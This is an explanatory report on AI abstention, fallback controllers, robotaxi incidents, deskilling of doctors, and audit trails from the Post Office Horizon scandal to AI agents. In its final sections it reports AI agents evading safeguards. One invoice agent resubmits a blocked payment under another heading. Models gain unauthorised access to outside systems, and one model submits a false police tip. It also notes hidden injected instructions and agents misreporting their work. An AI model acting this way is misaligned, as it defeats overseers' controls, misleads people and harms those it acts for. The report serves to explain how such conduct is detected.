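One way to set tighter limits is *abstention*, in which the system declines the cases it is least certain about and refers them to a person. *Coverage* is the share of cases the system answers, and *selective risk* is its error rate on those cases.

Suppose the system makes 50 errors when it reads all 1,000 scans. The hospital then has it refer the 200 scans it is least certain about to doctors, and these contain 30 of the errors. The system makes 20 errors on the remaining 800 scans, so its coverage is 80 per cent and its selective risk is 2.5 per cent, half the original error rate. To work out the overall error rate, the hospital also has to count the doctors' errors on the 200 referred scans.

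| Arrangement | System's errors | Doctors' errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system reads everything | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Doctors read the 200 least certain and err on 8% | 20 | 16 | 36 |
| The same, but overloaded doctors err on 15% | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Doctors read 200 scans picked at random and err on 8% | 40 | 16 | 56 |

The system would have misread 30 of the 200 referred scans (15 per cent), so the referrals help only if doctors misread fewer of them. Selective risk is 2.5 per cent whether the doctors are rested or overloaded, so a supplier could truthfully quote that figure even if the hospital gained nothing.

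The benefit of referral depends on the confidence scores. If the scores carry no information, the 200 scans sent to doctors are effectively chosen at random, and the hospital ends up with more errors than before. Referring more scans can also increase the total. If the next 100 contain only five of the system's errors and the doctors still err on 8 per cent, the total rises from 36 to 39.

### How well language models abstain

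Language models have not been good at declining questions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as asked. One question gives a dog's prescription as 5 milligrams per kilogram and asks how much to give her, but doesn't state her weight. A good response would ask for the weight or point out that it is missing. The researchers made more questions of this kind by deleting necessary information from mathematics and science problems.

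Some models recognised nearly all the questions in one set as being about things nobody knows, but on a set of medical questions they almost never abstained when they should have. Larger models did hardly better than smaller ones in the same family.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training two models for step-by-step reasoning made them worse at abstaining, with abstention falling by 24 per cent on average compared with the models they were built from. Giving a model more room to reason generally improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but did not help it abstain and sometimes made it less likely to do so. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing fact. The researchers suspect that the training rewards confident answers. Telling the models when to decline helped, though the researchers doubt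 that this fixes the underlying problem.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concluded that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to decline the unsolvable ones. If so, developers may be able to improve abstention without teaching the models anything new about the problems.

Both studies are from 2025 and are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. *AbstentionBench* also used a small language model to judge whether each response was an abstention, and that judge was right on 88 per cent of a sample labelled by people. A more basic limit is that an unanswerable question differs from a hard one. The scans in the example all have a right answer, and the hospital needs to know which ones the system is likely to get wrong. It can find out by running the system on old scans with known diagnoses, sorting them by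 confidence, and calculating the selective risk at each level of coverage. It would have to repeat this whenever the model or scanner changed.

### A simple controller in reserve

Abstention depends on the system recognising when it is unsure. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), the computer scientist Lui Sha described *Simplex*, a design that doesn't depend on this. A complex controller runs the machine most of the time because it performs better. A monitor tracks the machine's state and switches control to a simpler, verified controller if the machine gets too close to a safety limit. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose main flight software has a backup based on the older, well-understood control rules of the 747.

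The monitor has to act while the simple controller can still prevent harm. For a car whose simple controller only brakes, that means taking over while the distance to an obstacle is still at least:

Distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

A vehicle travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) that starts braking after 0.1 seconds and slows at 6 metres per second squared needs 2 + 33 = 35 metres to stop. If a wet road halves the deceleration, it needs 69 metres. The complex controller can be a neural network that nobody fully understands, because the engineers only have to verify the brakes, the monitor and the measurements the monitor uses.

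An agent that answers customers' letters has no clear limit that could trigger a fallback. Nobody can measure how close a draft is to misleading someone, and the harm may not appear for weeks. No simple program could take over and finish the letter, either. Some office work does have limits that a designer can state, such as a daily cap on an invoice agent's payments, and the fallback there is to stop paying.

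Simplex works better for flying and driving because speed, distance and angle can be measured and physics determines much of what happens next. But the monitor covers only the dangers its designers described, so a rule about stopping distance doesn't help once the car has hit someone.

### Cruise and the person under the car

On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs what happened next from reports commissioned by Cruise. The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles an hour and stopped less than two seconds later with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, it started moving again.

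The car was carrying out a planned response to a collision, which was to pull over and reach a *minimal risk condition*, the industry term for a stable stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. According to Cruise, the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A map error contributed, because the software did not register that the car was already in the outermost lane. The car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet and seriously injured her.

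Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. A different degraded mode stopped it when the software detected a slipping wheel, although the software did not detect that a trapped person was the cause. Without that mode, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Pulling over makes sense after a puncture but not when a person is under the car. The engineers who analysed the crash for Cruise identified no hardware or software failure, which suggests that, after misclassifying the situation, the software responded as its designers had specified. Koopman cautions that the reports were partly redacted and probably show the company in the best possible light.

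Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said that the new version would have kept the car still, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the US road safety regulator's closing note on its investigation. Koopman advises that a car should not move after a collision until it has established where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath it, and that a brief wait for remote staff is justified. He thinks criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have influenced Cruise's choice to clear the lane quickly. Staying still can also be unsafe, for instance on a railway crossing, so the car needs to know a good deal about its surroundings before it can treat any stopping place as a safe state.

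### Waymo and the queue for help

Waiting for remote staff left some of Waymo's driverless cars standing at intersections on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog.

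Waymo (2026) later gave the California Public Utilities Commission a timeline. Some lights failed as early as noon without causing notable problems for the cars. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, and at about 5:55 the company suspended its service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars operated in the affected area and recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The total includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion, so it doesn't show how many cars were stuck at dark lights.

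CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reported that Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 it had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for its whole fleet. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) put the fleet at more than 2,500 cars. If each car normally asked for help once an hour and each answer took 30 seconds, about 21 workers would be busy at a time, so 70 would look like more than enough. But if the 829 cars in the blackout each started asking every two minutes, they alone would need about 207 workers.

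There were probably enough workers to help cars that got into difficulty separately, but during the blackout hundreds of cars had the same difficulty on the same afternoon. This is a common-cause failure in which the cars share a need for help instead of a defective part. The surge also overloaded the next fallback, Waymo's hotline for emergency services, where Waymo said answers were delayed, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* by the city's transport authority (SFCTA). The authority reported that at least three cars hindered emergency services and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

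Police officers and firefighters therefore became an unplanned fallback. The head of the city's emergency department said they were becoming "default roadside assistance", as Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reported. One of her staff spent nearly an hour on hold with the company.

Sources differ on the cause. CBS News reported that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed, whereas Waymo's accounts describe a backlog of requests and don't mention a lost network. The cause affects the remedy, because hiring more remote workers wouldn't help a car that can't reach them.

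Philip Koopman, who wrote the analysis of the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars began having trouble. Doing so would have been a form of load shedding, which would have worked best before the queue formed. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Cyprus Mail that the government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

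Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. This reduces the load during a blackout, but it also removes some human checks when the streets are most confusing. The company evidently considers the cars good enough at dark junctions to justify that, and the 7,000 crossings are some evidence that they are.

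A car that gets no answer from remote staff needs a fallback it can carry out without them, such as turning into a side street and parking. A car stopped at a dark traffic light, with clear sensor readings all round, is in a much better position to do this than Cruise's car, which pulled over without waiting for help just after hitting someone. Another robotaxi may still be in the way. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, pointed out that some of the stalled cars were blocking one another, so remote staff may have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats every car separately.

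In July 2026 San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies, after Waymo cars were involved in gridlock on the Fourth of July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

### Doctors who had grown used to AI

People who rely on a system can also become worse at taking over when it fails. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

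*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*. Four Polish centres had introduced the software but still performed some examinations without it. The study compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, had a detection rate of 28.4 per cent before (226 of 795 examinations) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

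A fall of six points would mean 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000 examinations. But the examinations were not randomly assigned, and the review notes that a change in the mix of patients, the season or a longer trend could explain some of the difference. For example, if doctors used the AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, the unassisted rate would fall without any loss of skill.

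A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
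|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the AI period differed significantly from its rate before, but the trial was too small to rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to roughly 23 per cent, almost as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

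The two studies also measured different things. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary and fade once doctors stop using AI. This is less reassuring for a hospital whose software fails suddenly than for one that gives it up for good, because doctors facing a sudden failure will have used the software recently, much like the Polish doctors. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection did not decline after doctors began using AI, although the doctors may simply have improved with experience over that time.

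### Practice and staffing

Whether people can remain a fallback depends first on how much time they have to act. The Cruise car began to move a twentieth of a second after it stopped, and no remote worker could have intervened that quickly. The car has to either wait for a person or have an automatic fallback. Reading a scan usually allows minutes or hours, so a human fallback is at least possible there.

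Handing the work back to doctors also requires enough doctors. If a doctor can read 100 scans a day and the AI refers 200 of the day's 1,000, the hospital needs two doctors. If the AI fails, it needs ten, and no hospital will pay eight doctors to stand by. The hospital could read only the urgent scans. If there are 300 of these a day, three doctors can manage, but after three days 2,100 other scans are waiting. It could borrow doctors from neighbouring hospitals, but if they all use the same model as it does, they may all need help on the same day, just as Waymo's cars did. It is safer to have an agreement with a hospital that uses different software, or with doctors who normally do other work but still read scans regularly.

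Those doctors need practice without the AI. They can read some scans unaided and record their conclusions, and the AI can then check the scans before the reports go out, so patients need not lose the benefit of the AI. This is harder to arrange for a colonoscopy, because the examination is over by the time the AI has reviewed the recording.

The practice sessions also let the hospital measure unaided skill, but only by combining the results of many doctors. It needs about 800 examinations in each period to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 28 to 22 per cent.

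Staff should also practise the changeover, as the loss of Air France 447 showed. A doctor who takes over from a failed AI needs to know which scans it has finished, which have only a draft report, and which of its recent reports may be wrong.

All the doctors in the Polish and Norwegian studies had performed colonoscopies before they used AI, so neither study shows how well a doctor who has always had the software would manage without it. Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving AI mainly to trainees and doctors early in their careers, because these doctors found more polyps with it. Hospitals will also depend on them as the fallback in twenty years, so it would be sensible to keep part of their training free of AI, even if their supervisors have to check more of their work.

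## Audit trails: records that can settle what happened

Months after a hospital's AI system fails, a patient with a missed tumour may want to know who or what read her scan. The answer depends on an *audit trail*. Hospitals kept one for morphine long before they had computers. Each time a nurse takes a dose from the cupboard, she writes the time, the patient and the amount in a bound book with numbered pages, and a colleague signs as a witness. A record like this can settle a dispute if it has six properties:

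- It is complete. If every dose is in the book, the running balance matches the contents of the cupboard.
- It is attributable, so each entry leads to one person. A shared password or a signature on a colleague's behalf ruins this.
- It is ordered in time. Whether the patient stopped breathing before or after the dose may be the whole question.
- It is tamper-evident. People can still tear out a page, but the numbering shows that one has gone.
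- Someone keeps it long enough. A complaint may arrive a year after the dose.
- It is outside the control of whoever it records. A nurse who steals morphine should not be the only person with access to the book.

Programmers also keep *debugging logs* to help them find faults, but they choose what to record, change the format when it suits them and usually delete old entries within weeks. *Live monitoring* lets somebody act immediately, so an alarm can be useful even if nobody stores it. An *audit* is an examination by a person, and the audit trail is part of what they examine.

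Investigators can use an audit trail to reconstruct events, assign responsibility and find out what to change in the design. The trail prevents nothing by itself. It may deter people who expect somebody to read it, but a thief who knows that nobody checks the morphine book has little to fear from it.

### Hashes, chains and trees

Anyone with the right access can alter a computer file without leaving a mark, so software designers use a *hash* in place of numbered pages. A hash is a short number that a program calculates from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash is 256 bits long whether the file contains one word or a whole film. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Someone who noted a file's hash last year can therefore check whether today's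 copy is identical.

Hashing each entry separately isn't enough, because a forger could remove an entry along with its hash. In a *hash chain*, each hash also covers the one before it:

hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

H is the hashing method. If somebody alters entry 500 in a log of 1,000, its hash changes, so the hash of entry 501 changes too, and so on to the end. Anyone who recorded the last hash would see that it no longer matches.

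A forger who controls the whole log can recalculate all 501 hashes in a fraction of a second, so somebody else has to hold a recent hash. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), by Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, proposed a time-stamping service that its clients would not have to trust. The service would chain the clients' documents together, so it could not backdate one without contradicting certificates that other clients already held. Haber and Stornetta's company later printed a hash in the New York Times every week, and no forger could replace every copy of the newspaper.

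Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey (1998) described a scheme for protecting logs on a machine that an attacker might take over. The machine seals each log entry with a secret key, replaces the key with a new one calculated from it, and erases the old one. The calculation can't be reversed, so an attacker who breaks in at noon and finds the current key can forge entries from then on, but not the morning's entries. He can delete those earlier entries, but a trusted second machine that holds the original key will detect the gap.

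A chain is slow to check. To prove that one entry belongs to a log of a million, the log's keeper may have to supply the hashes of everything that came after it. A *Merkle tree*, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this. The program hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single hash remains, called the root. With eight entries there are three rounds of pairing. To check entry 5 against the root, an outsider needs only three other hashes:

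1. The hash of entry 6, which combines with that of entry 5 to give the hash for the pair.
2. The hash for entries 7 and 8, which combines with that result to cover entries 5 to 8.
3. The hash for entries 1 to 4, which completes the root.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576 entries, so 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, are enough to check one entry among a million. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach (2009) built a log this way that could also be used to prove that a later version only added to an earlier one. In a log of 80 million entries, the proof that an entry was present took about 3 kilobytes, compared with up to 800 megabytes for a plain hash chain.

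An entry can be false even with these protections. If a nurse records 10 milligrams, gives the patient 5 and pockets the rest, the hashes will show only that the entry hasn't been changed. The witness's signature is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the witness watched what the nurse did.

### Two hours of cockpit sound

Flight recorders show how a good record can help settle what happened. In the 1950s David Warren, an Australian chemist, was helping to investigate unexplained crashes of the Comet, the first jet airliner. He proposed a recorder that would store the crew's voices and the instrument readings and survive a crash. Pilots objected to being overheard at work, and the Australian authorities showed little interest at first, but Australia later became the first country to require cockpit voice recorders. Almost two years after Air France 447 crashed, searchers recovered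 its recorders from nearly 4,000 metres of water, which allowed investigators to describe the flight's last minutes second by second.

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9, flying as Alaska Airlines 1282, minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely, but investigators never heard what the crew had said during the emergency because the cockpit voice recorder had overwritten it. The recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound and continued to run on the ground, and nobody cut its power in time. This design preserves the last two hours of a flight when a crash stops the recorder, but it can erase the record of an emergency if the recorder keeps running after a safe landing.

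In May 2024 Congress passed a law requiring 25-hour cockpit voice recorders in US airliners, with six years to refit existing aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, had recommended them in 2018, and Europe already required them on new large aircraft. Pilots worry that employers could use the longer recordings against them. US law already bars the board from publishing cockpit audio, which protects pilots' privacy while preserving the evidence.

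The missing voice recording mattered less than missing paperwork. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel to repair some rivets and put it back without the four bolts that should have held it. Even an intact voice recording could not have shown who left them out. Boeing could not find any record of the removal, and the factory's security-camera footage had been overwritten too.

### A single record for the stock market

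After the Flash Crash of May 2010, US regulators took nearly five months to publish a full account of one afternoon's trading. Each exchange and broker kept its own records, with its own format, clock and names for customers. The SEC ordered a common record, the Consolidated Audit Trail, in 2012, but brokers didn't begin reporting to it until 2020. It tracks each order for US shares and share options from the customer's broker to the final trade.

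Those events are hard to put in order because the plan allows brokers' clocks to be wrong by up to 50 milliseconds. If two clocks err in opposite directions, their timestamps can differ by up to 100 milliseconds. An automated trader that sends 1,000 orders a second sends 100 in that time, and the timestamps alone can't show which of them came before another broker's order.

The trail costs far more than the SEC expected when it approved the plan in 2016, and its annual budget was over $200 million by 2024. Some investors' groups also object to a government-ordered database of everyone's trades, which hackers could steal and officials could search without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring the names, addresses and birth years of individual investors. Regulators can still trace a trade to a person by asking the broker who is behind an account number,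 but the extra step takes time. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the arrangement for sharing the costs, and the SEC began a general review of the system that year.

The trail doesn't cover futures, though the official account of the Flash Crash put much of the blame on a large sale of S&P 500 futures. If a similar crash happened, regulators would have a much better record of how the shares fell but would still need to match it with data from the futures market to explain why.

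### DigiNotar and the public certificate logs

Web browsers use signed files called *certificates* to check that they are connected to the right site. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, and made at least 531 false ones, including one for Google. Someone then used the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the break-in in July but did not tell the public or the browser makers. After an Iranian user reported a browser warning in late August, browsers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt within a month.

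The security firm Fox-IT could not establish how many certificates the intruder had made. DigiNotar kept many of its logs on the servers he had taken over, and he had tampered with the logs. The database also contained serial numbers that matched no known certificate. Blocking the 531 known bad certificates would not have protected users from any others, so the browser makers had to reject everything DigiNotar had signed, including the certificates of Dutch government services.

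Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency in response. An issuer sends each new certificate to public logs built as Merkle trees and gets back a signed promise to include it. Chrome has refused new certificates without such promises since 2018, and other major browsers now do the same. A thief can still obtain a false certificate, but to use it against most people he has to publish it where the site's owner can see it. A dishonest log operator could show one tree to the owner and another to the victim, so outsiders also need to compare the roots they receive.

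However, owners have to check the logs. In September 2025, Cloudflare learned that a Croatian issuer had issued 12 unauthorised certificates for Cloudflare's public DNS service, 1.1.1.1, over about a year and a half. The certificates had been in the public logs, but Cloudflare admitted that its own alerts had failed to pick them up.

### The Post Office and its accounts

From 2000 the British Post Office kept every branch's accounts on Horizon, a computer system built and run by the company that became Fujitsu's British arm. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have. Every four or five weeks the *subpostmaster*, the self-employed person running the branch, counted what was there and had to make up any shortfall. Between 1999 and 2015 more than 700 branch managers were convicted of crimes after Horizon made it appear that money was missing, according to Rowe's *Police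 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*. The Post Office brought many of the prosecutions itself.

A group of 555 subpostmasters sued. The High Court's ruling on the computer system, Fraser's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019), describes in unusual detail what records existed and who looked at them.

Fujitsu kept an audit store for Horizon that recorded the keys staff pressed in each branch. Data could be written to it only once but read any number of times. The Post Office's own expert called it the "gold standard" for branch accounts. But the experts on both sides agreed that the Post Office did not consult the full audit data before deciding what to do about a discrepancy. It relied on management reports from other systems, mainly one called Credence. Credence didn't record every keystroke, and its clock differed from Fujitsu's by an hour. In 2011 the auditors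 Ernst & Young warned that several users could alter its reports, including ones the Post Office might use as evidence.

A case from the branch at Lepton, in Yorkshire, shows why the choice of record mattered. In October 2012 a customer paid a telephone bill of £76.09. According to Credence, the subpostmaster then reversed the payment, so the Post Office demanded the money from him. He paid but denied the reversal, and hired a forensic accountant. A Fujitsu engineer eventually checked the audit data and found that the subpostmaster had not reversed the payment. Few people would hire an accountant over £76, but if he had not, the Post Office would have kept money it had no right to.

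The Post Office argued that it could not reasonably "crack open" a sealed store hundreds of times a day. In many years it issued more than 100,000 corrections to branch accounts, and Fujitsu charged hundreds of pounds for each request beyond a certain number. Fraser accepted that nobody needed the audit data for every correction, but he saw no good reason not to consult it when a subpostmaster disputed one, especially before a prosecution. If each request cost £500, checking 100,000 corrections would cost £50 million a year, but checking only 1,000 disputed ones would cost £500,000.

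Subpostmasters could not open the audit store. They could see their own transactions for 42 days, later 60, and print them on till rolls. Accounts were due every four or five weeks, so even 60 days covered two accounting periods at most. Many faults lay in central systems that subpostmasters could not see, so they depended for evidence on the Post Office, which was accusing them.

### Changes that looked like the subpostmaster's

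The biggest gap in the audit trail concerned transactions inserted by Fujitsu's own staff. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that he had been able to insert transactions into branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. Fujitsu's witnesses denied this in writing but, shortly before they testified, conceded that he was right. Horizon's chief architect confirmed that such a transaction would look as though the subpostmaster had made it.

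Everyone in Fujitsu's support centre had one of these powerful access roles for many years, although internal documents recorded that they weren't supposed to. Before 2009, there were no logs of what these users did. From then until July 2015, the logs showed only when a user logged on and off. Fujitsu also had forms for authorising changes to branch data, but staff completed a fair number of them after the change had been made, and in many cases the person who requested a change was also the one meant to monitor it.

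Horizon therefore had a detailed record of the subpostmasters and almost no record of the people who could alter their accounts. Hash chains would not have helped, because they would have preserved a transaction recorded under the wrong name. To make the record attributable, Fujitsu would have had to label every inserted transaction with the engineer's identity and log it where engineers could not access it. The trial also found gaps and duplicate entries in the audit store itself.

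A different set of records, which nobody had designed as an audit trail, did most to settle the case. Fujitsu's engineers wrote a ticket for each reported problem and an entry for each known error. The subpostmasters' expert, Jason Coyne, and his team examined about 7,500 of these. In February 2006 one engineer had written that a problem had been around for years and affected a number of branches most weeks. Staff also tended to close tickets as user error, sometimes when the ticket already showed that it was not, so a count of the closing codes would have been worthless. Fraser trusted the engineers' notes because they had written them candidly. Fujitsu disclosed another 5,000 error entries only after the trial.

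### Two in a million

The Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, tried to show statistically that Horizon could not be to blame. He estimated a chance of about two in a million that a given bug had affected a given claimant's branch in a given month.

Fraser rejected the calculation as having no value as evidence. Bugs did not affect branches at random. One seems to have affected only branches with an outreach service, and another only foreign-exchange transactions. The claimants weren't a random sample either, since they had sued because their accounts were wrong. Horizon produced about 3 million sets of branch accounts over its life, so a bug with a two-in-a-million chance of affecting any one set would affect about six, and those six subpostmasters would be among the most likely to end up in court. Someone has to check a branch's records to find out whether its subpostmaster is one of the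 six, because a low average error rate can't show that.

Worden himself accepted that there was strong evidence that at least 12 bugs had caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts. Fraser found that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust", and that the 2010 online version was only slightly better and did not justify the Post Office's confidence in it. He also found a material risk that either version had caused a given shortfall. He excluded from these criticisms the version in use since 2017, which both experts considered fairly robust, and he made no finding about who at the Post Office had known what.

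### The presumption that computers work

Earlier courts had mostly taken Horizon's figures as correct. Until 2000, anyone relying on a computer record in an English criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule just as Horizon was reaching the branches. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise, so a subpostmaster had to point to a fault, but Fujitsu held the fault records.

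But the old rule required proof that each machine was sound, which took time for little benefit because most computer evidence, such as telephone bills and till receipts, is uncontroversial. In 2021 a group of lawyers and computer scientists, including Bev Littlewood, who helped develop the theory of programs that fail together, proposed a compromise in which the party relying on a system would first have to disclose its known errors, its audits and its controls over who could change the data. Under that rule the Post Office would have had to produce Fujitsu's tickets at the start of each prosecution. The Ministry of Justice asked for views on reforming the presumption in January 2025.

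In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions after finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or disclose what it knew. Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office still "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" when it prosecuted people, as Payne (2025) reported. STV News' *Post Office Inquiry* adds that Fujitsu and Post Office employees also knew about bugs in the online version. The inquiry linked 13 suicides to the scandal, and another ten people had tried to kill themselves.

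That volume deals mainly with the harm to the victims and their compensation. The other five will cover the history of Horizon and who was responsible. Williams (2026), in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, said in July that these volumes were "some months away", partly because he must first let the people he criticises respond. None had appeared by mid-November. According to Rowe, the police are concentrating on 15 suspects and have interviewed 12 of them under caution. They hope to have files ready for prosecutors by late 2027 or early 2028, nearly three decades after the first conviction.

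## Audit trails for AI decisions and agents

Horizon's audit store recorded the keys that staff pressed, which was enough to show that the subpostmaster at Lepton had not reversed a payment. A similar log of an AI agent's actions would explain very little. The same invoice can lead to a payment on Monday and a query on Tuesday because the developer has updated the model, somebody has edited the agent's instructions, or the agent has looked up a different file. An outsider reconstructing the decision needs a record of the model version, the instructions and the files the agent used, as well as what it did.

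### One payment in six entries

Suppose the invoice agent pays £4,800 to a thief, who has sent a forged invoice with a new account number ending in 9026. The supplier's real account ends in 4417. Six entries in the audit trail would let an outsider work out what happened.

| Entry | Recorded by | Content | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 09:14:02 | Agent software | Task 7731 begins. Model version requested, version served, settings, full instructions, copy of the invoice | Whether the agent misread a good invoice or correctly read a forged one |
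| 2. 09:14:05 | Supplier database | The agent reads the supplier's details as they stood that morning: account ending 4417 | Whether the firm had the right account number at the time |
| 3. 09:14:09 | Action gate | The agent proposes to pay £4,800 to 9026. The rule gate blocks it because the accounts differ | The fact that a safeguard caught the forgery |
| 4. 09:14:21 | Action gate | The agent proposes the payment again, as a change of bank details. The gate refers it to a person | The fact that the agent found a way around the refusal |
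| 5. 09:31:40 | Approval screen | A named accountant approves the payment. Copy of what the screen showed | Who overrode the block, and whether they could see both account numbers |
| 6. 09:31:44 | Bank | The bank accepts the payment to 9026 and issues a reference | Whether the money left, and where it went |

The third entry is the easiest to leave out, because no money moved. Without it, the firm would see only that the agent raised a sensible query and the accountant answered it wrongly, and would probably retrain the accountant. The entry shows that the rule worked, but that the agent could resubmit a blocked payment under another heading. The firm can fix this by showing the reviewer every earlier refusal for the same invoice.

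Five systems made these entries, each with its own clock, so matching them by time alone would be risky. Horizon's two sets of records, for example, differed by an hour. Every entry should therefore carry the task number.

An audit trail needs a separate field for the model version served because it can differ from the version requested. When Yang collected verdicts from one AI judge, an older model supplied 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only trace of the substitution was a field naming the model that had answered each call. Yang's archived verdicts lack that field, so nobody can use them to check whether this had happened before.

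### Running the decision again

An investigator could give the same model the same invoice and see whether it makes the same mistake. This is called *replay*, and it can fail even if the trail is complete.

The first difficulty is that a model's output varies. Developers usually let a model choose its next word partly at random, but the output can vary even with the randomness switched off. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab put one question to a model 1,000 times with the randomness set to zero and got 80 different answers, all beginning with the same 102 tokens. Computers round the results of their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depended on how many other requests the server was handling. Fixing the order made all 1,000 answers identical but slowed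 the model down.

Small differences matter more in a long task. If each of an agent's 50 steps has a 98 per cent chance of coming out the same, the whole run has only a 36 per cent chance of doing so.

The model may also be unavailable, because a firm that rents one can't run it after the developer withdraws it. Anthropic promised in 2025 to keep the *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, of every model it has released to the public for as long as the company exists, but that doesn't give customers access. The October 2026 practices ask developers to preserve weights and test environments as far as an investigation needs them, according to The Vanguard USA.

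Outside data changes too. By the time anyone investigates the £4,800 payment, staff may have corrected the supplier's details or the thief may have taken down a web page the agent read. The firm can store every response the agent received and feed them back during the replay. This works until the agent acts differently from the first time and requests a page the firm never stored.

Even a perfect replay shows how the model tends to behave rather than what it did on the day. Anthropic used replays to study such a tendency in September 2026, when it assessed four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during misconfigured security tests. One of the models had stopped when it realised that the systems were real. The original record alone could not show how often it would do so. Researchers re-ran the model many times from points in the transcript, and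 it usually carried on, so they concluded that the stop may have been lucky.

### The agent's account and the bank's

If the agent writes "payment sent" in its summary but the bank has no record of the payment, the firm should believe the bank. The bank's records come from the system that moves the money, and the agent cannot edit them. The agent may have sent a request that timed out, or reported a planned payment as completed. A forged invoice may also have contained hidden instructions about what to report. In TechRadar, the co-founder of Mitiga likewise advises organisations to treat an agent's account of itself as only a claim.

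The receiving system's record can still leave out who acted. On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anderson (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the police found it in the site's tip records only after the company told them. The tip appeared to come from a person who might know something about the case, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police's own records could therefore show that a tip had arrived and that a filter had marked it as spam, but not that an AI had written it.

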